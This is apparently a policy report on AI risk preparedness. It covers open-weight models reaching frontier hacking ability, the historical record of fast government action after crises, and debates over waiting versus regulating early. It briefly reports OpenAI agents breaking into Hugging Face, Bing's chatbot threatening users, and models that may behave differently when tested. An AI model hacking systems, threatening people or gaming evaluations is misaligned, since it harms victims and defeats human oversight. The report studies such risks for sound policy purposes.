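On October 23 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added at the end, and promises the weights by November 4. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for Kimi K3. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

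By November 10, the testing company Vals had found that an open-weight DeepSeek model was only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group, according to the Kyrgyzstan news outlet K-News (*DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом*, 2026).

None of these results directly compares open-weight models with Mythos Preview on the same tests. Together they suggest that open-weight models reached roughly its level between late September and early November, about 175 to 217 days after the announcement. If open-weight developers had stayed their usual 4 to 7 months behind the earlier trend, a model seven months ahead of that trend should have given defenders 11 to 14 months, but defenders seem to have had six or seven.

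Measured against even the earlier date, several steps were in time:

| Step | Day | Days before late September (day 175) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to the banks | 0 | 175 |
| Executive order | 56 | 119 |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 66 | 109 |
| Opening of Gold Eagle | 98 | 77 |
| Testing framework finalised | By 146 | At least 29 |
| Most reported flaws fixed | Not reached by November | None |

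Only some of these steps protect against open-weight models. The Commerce Department could use export controls to switch off Anthropic's models, but it has no comparable power to withdraw weights that a Chinese company has already published. The testing framework applies to developers who choose to cooperate with the US government. The bank warning and Gold Eagle are more useful against open-weight models because they can lead to better defences, but their value depends on the repairs that follow. The warning gap for those repairs was already open in November and still growing.

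Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview still gained valuable time. Without it, attackers could have tried to get round the model's safeguards from the first day, instead of waiting for Fable 5 in June or an open-weight equivalent in the autumn. The government did not order this delay and might not have had the legal power to do so in April.

### The task force and the cryptography dispute

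On October 4, nearly six months after the Mythos announcement, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three weeks earlier, he had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. The task force could help coordinate the Treasury, Commerce Department, NSA and CISA, whose separate decisions had caused some of the confusion in June. But the announcement itself does not give it new legal powers or trained staff.

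The next dispute concerned AI companies' internal discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and stored data. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and restrict any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

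The June order did not cover this situation. Its framework applies to access to powerful models before their release, while the NSA wanted to limit what companies did with models they may not have planned to release. The agency made a request instead of giving an order. On December 5 the two companies said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

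A pause would give governments and companies more time to replace weak methods before others learned how to break them, but it would also delay the research that shows which methods need replacing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If another laboratory finds the same weaknesses, a pause at Anthropic and OpenAI will protect the public only if engineers have used the time to install stronger methods. Replacing a widely used method has previously taken more than a decade.

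## How often crises lead to fast action

The bank rescue of 2008, the USA PATRIOT Act and Operation Warp Speed are famous partly because the US government acted quickly. Historians write much less about disasters that changed nothing. People who judge by the best-known cases will therefore overestimate how often crises lead to fast action.

### The selection problem

Suppose that 100 crises occur. Governments respond to 12 of them within three months, respond more slowly to another 8 and do nothing important about the other 80. A generation later, people remember most of the fast responses but few of the failures to act:

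| Outcome | All crises | Crises people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Fast action | 12 | 10 |
| Slow action | 8 | 3 |
| No important action | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 17 |

Someone who studies the 17 remembered crises finds fast action in 10 of them, or 59 percent. The true share among all 100 crises is 12 percent. Studying the 17 more carefully would not correct the error, because the missing information is about the other 83.

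These figures are invented, but even specialists find the bias hard to avoid. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Thomas Birkland (2019) admits that nobody can know how strongly an event focused attention until its effects appear, and he has looked for those effects over the following two years. He therefore calls a new disaster only a "potential" focusing event. A list of past focusing events leaves out the disasters that politicians ignored.

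### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of why some crises lead to new laws. In the late 1970s he interviewed people who worked on US federal health and transport policy, and published his account in 1984. He found that three things develop largely separately: officials become aware of a problem, specialists work out proposals (often years before anyone wants them), and elections or changes in public mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A "policy window" opens when all three come together, and it usually closes soon.

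A crisis can make everyone aware of a problem in a day, but action still requires a workable proposal and enough votes. Birkland concludes that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a new policy by itself. Opponents also know that public alarm fades quickly, so they try to slow the debate until people start asking what the remedy will cost.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Its statistical models measure how much attention each event drew, given its deaths, damage and reach, so they do not show what share of disasters led to a law. The individual cases differ widely. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, which ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress. The spill made a law much more likely, but Congress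 still took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act.

A crisis may also lead to action by forcing a vote, even if it changes few legislators' minds. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* examined how members of Congress voted after five shocks, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. On average, members were less likely to support the bills tied to these disasters, perhaps partly because those bills were more demanding than usual. All five shocks led to a vote, so the study leaves out disasters after which Congress never voted.

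### What larger samples show

The selection problem is smaller when researchers start with a list of places or disasters and then look for policy changes. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) did this for 85 countries. Governments had graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, such as early warning and preparedness, under a United Nations agreement. The researchers compared each country's average grades for 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then checked whether countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period had improved more.

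About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with worse disasters than usual tended to report slightly less than the others. The relationship was very weak, and it stayed weak when the researchers accounted for national income and measured disasters in several ways. For example, Chile and Japan both suffered far more deaths from natural hazards than their long-term averages, but Chile's grade rose by 0.85 points while Japan's barely changed.

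Governments rated their own progress, and a disaster may make officials more honest about weaknesses, which would hide some real improvement. Averages over several years also cannot show how quickly a government passed any particular measure. But if severe disasters usually led to much better protection, a sample of this size should have shown some sign of it.

American state legislatures considered 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, according to a study of gun laws. Poliquin, who co-wrote the study, says the researchers collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They compared states before and after a mass shooting with all the other states.

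State legislators introduce more gun bills after mass shootings, but *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled. The study could have missed a small increase in stricter laws, since states enact few laws of any one kind in a year. Still, legislators responded to mass shootings by passing what their party already favoured. People who expect a disaster to lead to a particular safeguard are also assuming that its supporters will be in power.

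### Why legislatures hand over power

When Congress does act in an emergency, it tends to give the executive broad powers and leave the details for later. The law professors Posner and Vermeule conclude this in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, which compares the responses to September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that legislators have little real choice because the public demands speed, nobody knows how bad the crisis will get, and members of Congress know they understand it less well than executive officials do.

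Seven days after September 11, Congress authorised the president to use "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Critics said Congress had panicked and surrendered power by passing this law and the PATRIOT Act. Posner and Vermeule think the critics were only partly right. Congress cut back much of what President George W. Bush's officials had asked for, but still gave them far more power than they had before the attacks.

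Courts were slower to set limits. The Supreme Court first decided a case on the president's counterterrorism powers in 2004, and it ruled against the military commissions for terrorism suspects in 2006. By then the fear of another attack had faded and Bush had lost much of his credibility.

In their view, that loss of credibility also explains why Bush's officials claimed less power for themselves in 2008. A president whom few people trust may therefore get emergency powers more slowly, or with more conditions. The bank rescue also divided people more, because it was easier to see who gained and who paid.

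Delegation shortens the decision stage partly by leaving hard choices to later stages, so it saves little time if an agency first has to write detailed rules, as regulators did for the Volcker rule. The comparison of 2001 with 2008 covers only two crises, both under the same president. Both were chosen because Congress acted, so the comparison helps predict what an emergency law will look like, but not how often Congress will pass one.

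### Disasters and treaties

People who hope that an AI accident would lead to international cooperation often point to four earlier shocks: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic. Three of the four led to a new treaty. They are well documented and their outcomes differ, which makes them useful for studying how treaties come about. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, because nobody picked them at random. Adding three less celebrated shocks from the same fields lowers the share to three out of seven:

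| Shock | New treaty | Time from the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | – |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions on nuclear accidents, 1986 | 5 months |
| SARS epidemic, 2003 | None, but countries revised existing health rules in 2005 | – |
| Ebola epidemic in West Africa, 2014 | None | – |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None, only a non-binding action plan | – |
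| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | More than 5 years |

After Chernobyl, governments agreed unusually quickly. Fallout had crossed many borders, and everyone could trace it to one Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. Without the agency, the two sides in the Cold War would first have had to agree on a host for the talks.

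The 1986 conventions also required fairly little. Countries promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents and to help when one happened, but they did not have to change how they ran their reactors. They did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

The ozone treaty came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, but 13 years after the first warning. In 1974, chemists had warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. By the time scientists reported the hole, the UN's environment programme had already done preparatory work for a treaty. The chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes that it could sell at a profit, and it came to support regulation.

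These cases suggest five conditions that help a shock lead to a treaty: an existing institution with the right experts, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with roughly compatible interests, and a ready remedy. Chernobyl met most of them. The pandemic harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines. Their eventual agreement has no direct enforcement, and the United States did not join.

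All five conditions are plausible, but there are more conditions than treaties, so the cases cannot show which conditions matter. Almost any result would be easy to explain afterwards. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was again available to organise a response, but no treaty followed. This may be because less of the harm crossed borders, or because the treaties governments most needed already existed.

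### Three responses that took years

Governments sometimes fail to act even when they understand the danger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) distinguishes such cases from failures to notice a danger, and its clearest example is nuclear weapons. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed placing atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan's conditions and tested its own bomb in 1949.

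The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more willing to compromise. They set up a direct communications link the following June and signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty came ten months after the crisis but 17 years after the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The crisis helped the two sides finish a test ban they had been negotiating since 1958, but the treaty didn't require them to give up any weapons.

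The US Congress has often paid quickly for relief after natural disasters, but it has been slow to fund more useful work on prevention, such as strengthening buildings or moving homes away from rivers. Birkland reports in *Lessons of Disaster* that a federal grant programme for prevention spent less than 2 percent as much as general disaster relief between 1988 and mid-1996. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress increased the grants and made it easier to buy out owners of flooded homes, but communities could still get the money only after a disaster.

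Congress did not create a general programme for prevention before disasters until 2000, half a century after its first general disaster relief law. A later study estimated that each dollar spent on prevention brought four dollars in benefits. Birkland attributes the delay to political rewards, because voters notice relief immediately but seldom notice damage that never happened. Each new flood made relief more urgent and delayed work on prevention until people had less reason to think about it.

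Similar crises can have very different effects on federal gun control. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, 54 senators voted to extend background checks to more gun sales, six short of the 60 they needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Thirty-two days later, and nine and a half years after Sandy Hook, President Joe Biden signed a law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for crisis programmes.

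### The chance of action and its speed

The chance that a crisis brings a response in time is

P(in time) = P(action) × P(fast enough, given action)

If, for illustration, 40 percent of crises lead to serious action and half of those responses are fast enough, the chance that a crisis leads to fast enough action is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent. Someone who looks only at crises that led to serious action would put the chance at 50 percent, because they would leave out the 60 percent of crises that didn't.

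Speed is much easier to measure, because a law that passes has a date. These US federal laws all followed a sudden shock:

| Law | Shock | Days from shock to signature |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | September 11 | 7 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | 18 |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 2022 | Uvalde shooting | 32 |
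| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | September 11 | 45 |
| Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | *Exxon Valdez* spill | 512 |

The median time from shock to signature for these five laws is 32 days. Congress can clearly pass a law within two months of a shock, but five well-known laws are not a fair sample of crisis legislation. The median also doesn't cover what happens after signing, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that results often fall short of what the government adopted.

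For comparison with ordinary lawmaking, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Several of the enacted measures had taken more than a year to become law:

| Measure | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|
| Part of a law against human trafficking | 435 |
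| AI training for federal purchasing staff | 445 |
| Research fellowships at the National Weather Service | 664 |

Hung and colleagues give these as examples of delay and do not calculate an average. Even the shortest took more than twice as long as AISI's upper estimate of seven months for the open-weight lag. A law passed in 32 days would have a compression of about 0.07 against the 445-day example, but the comparison is loose because training purchasing staff was not urgent.

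The usual time to pass a disputed law is probably longer than the recorded time. A bill dies at the end of each two-year Congress, and the count restarts if a member introduces it again, so no bill can record much more than two years, even if its supporters have been trying for ten. Bills that never pass have no enactment time, so an average would leave them out and have the same selection problem as a list of famous crises.

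The chance that a crisis leads to action is much harder to estimate. The study of 85 countries and the study of state gun laws both suggest that an ordinary disaster does little, on average, to strengthen protection, but neither gives a percentage that could apply to AI. Seven shocks produced three treaties, but that sample is too small and selective to give a reliable rate. The true share is probably lower, since all seven shocks are well known.

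Those averages may understate how often an extreme crisis leads to fast action. Most of the floods and shootings in the larger samples were far smaller national shocks than September 11 or the failure of Lehman Brothers, and a government that ignores an ordinary flood may still act when it fears for the whole country. Crises on that scale are too rare to provide a large sample.

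## Waiting for a crisis or clearer evidence before regulating AI

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He said that AI rules had to be based on empirical evidence. Several of the state's members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, had argued that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and they wanted to know more before accepting binding rules. Waiting does little harm if a government can respond in time once the evidence arrives, possibly through a crisis, but it may do great harm if the government can't.

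### The case for waiting

SB 1047 shows how an early rule can miss its target. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, note in *Radical Optionality* that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model only months later, in January 2025. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered the model, and changing the threshold would have required another bill.

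Congress made a similar mistake with home taping. It passed a law on digital audio recorders in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Bad rules also tend to last. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it may not fix a poor rule for years, and by then companies and officials have organised their work around it.

Rules can also prevent useful work. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power, which strict regulation arguably made too expensive to compete. They think hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear plants would have prevented. Delaying a useful technology can kill people, though the number in this case depends on how many plants companies would otherwise have built.

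Many people favour some version of waiting before regulating AI, though they disagree about much else. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of them and criticises the view. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same instructions, restricting a chatbot achieves little. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. A group of 17 academics would demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, goes further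 and would mostly limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping the industry write voluntary standards.

Waiting has a drawback that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

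Supporters of waiting stress how little anyone knows early on, while those who favor early rules argue that change becomes harder later. Collingridge recommended making decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. In a related argument, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping options open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit calculations miss. For example, a government that delays damming a valley can still build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it.

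The argument for keeping options open does not always favour waiting to regulate. A law that is hard to repeal removes options, but so does the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which cannot be undone.

### What Europe and the United States have put off

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its requirements due to begin in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit decisions, education and policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cobalt says the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, were delayed by 12 months to August 2, 2028.

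The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains why. The technical standards, national authorities and testing arrangements were all late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The amendment does not claim that the risks were smaller than expected. In this report's terms, the EU had finished the decision stage but was delayed in the building stage.

People on both sides can use this example. The EU passed detailed duties before anyone could tell companies exactly how to comply, and then took about eight months from the European Commission's November 2025 proposal just to change the dates. But starting work on the standards later would hardly have made them ready sooner. The EU also retreated only in part. The law firm Steptoe notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists two new bans.

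US federal officials have resisted binding rules more generally. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as an attempt to shield the industry from hard regulation. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI, and his June 2026 order ruled out compulsory licensing.

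In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Supporters presented the ban as caution about premature rules. Winter and Bullock object that it would have been a firm, long commitment made under the same uncertainty, since Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws. They would have Congress wait to override state laws until it knows which ones are harmful.

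### When waiting pays

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Waiting pays when

G > p × L

where G is the expected saving from better-aimed rules, p the chance that a harm which early rules would have prevented occurs during the warning gap (before the response works), and L the cost of that harm.

The figures below are invented. The first case is a faulty AI hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants, whom courts can later compensate. The second is an engineered disease that spreads worldwide.

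| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from better-aimed rules (G) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance of harm during the gap (p) | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of the harm (L) | $3 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Expected loss from waiting (p × L) | $0.6 billion | $10 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Act early |
| Chance at which the choice changes (G ÷ L) | 67% | 0.2% |

Waiting is right for the hiring tool unless the chance of harm is above about 67 percent, but for the disease only if the chance is below 0.2 percent. Nobody can measure an AI risk that precisely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates also applies to people who want to wait, because they are implicitly betting that the chance is very small. If the early rules would prevent the disease only half the time, the expected loss from waiting falls to $5 billion, which is still more than the saving.

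The model stops being useful if someone treats L as infinite, for example because everyone might die. Any chance of that loss above zero would then justify any rule. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could be just as large, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. So G has to include the harm done by delaying useful AI, which is as hard to estimate as the danger from AI.

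The chance of harm also depends on how long the gap lasts. Suppose the 1 percent risk of the disease is spread evenly over a gap of 12 months. If preparation cuts the gap to 2 months, the risk falls to about 0.17 percent and the expected loss to $1.7 billion, slightly less than the saving. Preparation can therefore make it worthwhile to wait for better evidence when it otherwise wouldn't be.

### Rules that produce evidence

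Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They do not favor either option in their survey, but they report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies acted without proof of danger, but they can remove a safeguard far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

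Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence is less neutral than it sounds, partly because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft changed the chatbot but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, such as openly offensive answers, and may neglect subtler bias. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986.

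Lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers in their products, because an opponent in court could obtain the document. Regulators who wait for clearer evidence may therefore be waiting for records that don't exist, unless the law requires companies to keep them.

Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 process rules, including registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU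 had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require incident reports.

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues found that 5 of the 17 academics who asked for strong evidence in an article had commercial ties that the article did not disclose.

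Such ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much more indirect.

Their claim that process rules cost almost nothing may also be too strong. Many of the duties the EU postponed concern risk assessment and record-keeping, and the EU found them more burdensome than expected. Casper and colleagues' proposals may be less burdensome because they mostly apply to a few large developers.

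### Whether a warning shot will come

People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident that alarms the world early enough to prevent something worse. Some of them hope for one, but others argue on AI safety forums that a useful warning shot may never come because it would have to meet many conditions at once. It would have to happen while there is still time to act, and be sudden, shocking and surprising enough to change people's minds. People would also have to blame AI for it and want to restrict AI development, and someone would need to have a workable proposal ready.

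If each of these seven conditions independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, an incident would have about a 21 percent chance of meeting all seven. With five such incidents, the chance that at least one met them all would be 69 percent. That is probably too optimistic, since a fifth incident would surprise people less than the first.

A pandemic that terrorists started with the help of AI would be shocking enough, but it would be harder to prove that a chatbot had played a part than to establish the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still disagree about. Governments would also want AI to help develop a vaccine. A cyberattack might be easier to trace, but the obvious response is to use more AI for defence, as Anthropic's partners did after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview.

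*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, AI companies could say that a biological attack showed the need for better AI defences. The supplement also says that research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unhindered worldwide in August 2025, even though COVID-19 had given governments good reason to restrict it. The US government did seem inclined to stop funding such research.

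The book calls on governments to halt the development of superintelligence now, so it has a reason to discourage waiting. But its supplement also gives an example that favours the other side. Some US officials wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq before September 11, and they used the attacks to do it, although Iraq had not carried them out. People with a plan can sometimes use a crisis even when it has little to do with their aim.

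Other forum writers think useful incidents have become more likely. Companies replace their models every few months, and the models are excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so a system may try something harmful before it can succeed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to fit this description. The incident got wide attention, but the main results so far have been investigations, changes inside OpenAI and a lawsuit by California.

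Another reply is that governments don't need a disaster to act. Politicians would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, so they may come to treat the danger like the threat of war. Proponents note that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the US government first responded by building the bomb, so the example is a poor precedent for restraint.

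Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, are more hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. They argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding international rules almost impossible in normal times, and that a crisis may be the only chance to agree on them. Their case studies suggest that rules made after a crisis work best when the institutions and experts already exist, and they recommend that governments prepare by drafting treaties and setting up emergency powers, for example, rather than simply waiting.

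### If AI progress accelerates

The case for waiting depends on evidence accumulating faster than AI changes. That would be much less likely in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI and years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that, after full automation, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A government that then waited six months for a study would see as much AI progress as five years would bring at today's pace.

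The estimate comes from limited historical data and assumes no other obstacle appears. Researchers might lack enough computing power for experiments, some tasks might resist automation, and training a leading model can take three months or more. AI could also speed up safety research, so some evidence might arrive sooner. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders could both speed up. Protection against disease would speed up less, because people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

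Nobody outside the AI companies can easily tell how close this acceleration is. The paper therefore puts gathering information first and suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course that they call "radical optionality". Governments would hold back heavy rules for now but quickly build the capacity to regulate well later. The argument starts from four assumptions: AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, nobody knows what such systems will do, their military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable, and building the capacity for that oversight takes years. Someone who rejects the first assumption has little reason to accept the rest of the plan. (Winter also co-wrote the paper on an intelligence explosion, so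 the two works are not independent support for each other.)

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give governments better information. Companies would publish their safety plans, report more sensitive details to a government office in confidence, and later let auditors check both. Employees could report serious dangers even if no law had been broken. Winter and Bullock argue that this need not be burdensome. Under a rule the Commerce Department proposed during Joe Biden's presidency, about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after Trump cancelled Biden's AI order.

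Governments would also hire more experts than they need today, and the United States could keep a reserve of specialists from private companies to call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute already receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart. Where rules are necessary, Winter and Bullock want agencies to define which models the rules cover, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. This approach would have made the threshold in SB 1047 easier to correct, but it also gives unelected officials more power.

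The plan is "radical" because it would involve almost unlimited public spending. Its proponents argue that so much is at stake that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worthwhile. But this reasoning could justify nearly any project, and it does not help a government with a limited number of skilled people decide what to do first.

Critics may also fear that an agency with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies closely. They leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use these against its opponents or against companies it dislikes. Their caution is reasonable, but it means a government could know exactly how dangerous a model was and still lack a lawful way to stop its release.

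Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in the newsletter AI Frontiers in July. A reader commented there that the harder problem was deciding when to use the option. If officials wait for certainty before using the capacity they have built, they will repeat the original delay.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment can settle that question beforehand by naming a dangerous ability and the measures that must follow when a model reaches it. For example, if tests show that a model can attack a well-defended network without help, its developer must keep the weights private and give defenders access first. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold, legislators can debate the rule calmly, and companies face no new burden until then.

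In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* identifies several weaknesses in these voluntary commitments. Developers set very different thresholds, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and a company under pressure from competitors may not keep its promise. A law could address some of these weaknesses by setting common thresholds and requiring independent tests. The tests could still miss that a model has crossed a threshold, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

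An if-then rule mainly reduces the time it takes to recognize a problem and decide how to respond, so governments and companies still have to start early on any training or software repairs that the response requires.

### A pilot study of crisis capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, published in August 2026, tried to identify the abilities a government would need to have ready. It collected scenarios in four areas: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. It selected them for variety instead of likelihood, because a plan for the most likely crisis can fail in a slightly different one. Britain, for example, ranked influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

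The researchers described each capability as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects.

The researchers rated 13 government capabilities and judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. Biological and cyber crises were partial exceptions, because existing institutions could handle some of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that had prepared 11 of them could still fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities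 a government might choose. When the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, containing a model's deployment ranked first and mobilising institutions ranked almost last.

These results are very preliminary, and the researchers say they treat the rankings as tentative. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did so themselves rather than asking a panel of outside experts. When several scenarios fitted the same description, they preferred the more severe one, which probably made governments look less ready than they would be in a milder crisis. The ratings describe what governments in general could do, and the researchers left for later work an audit of what any particular government has.
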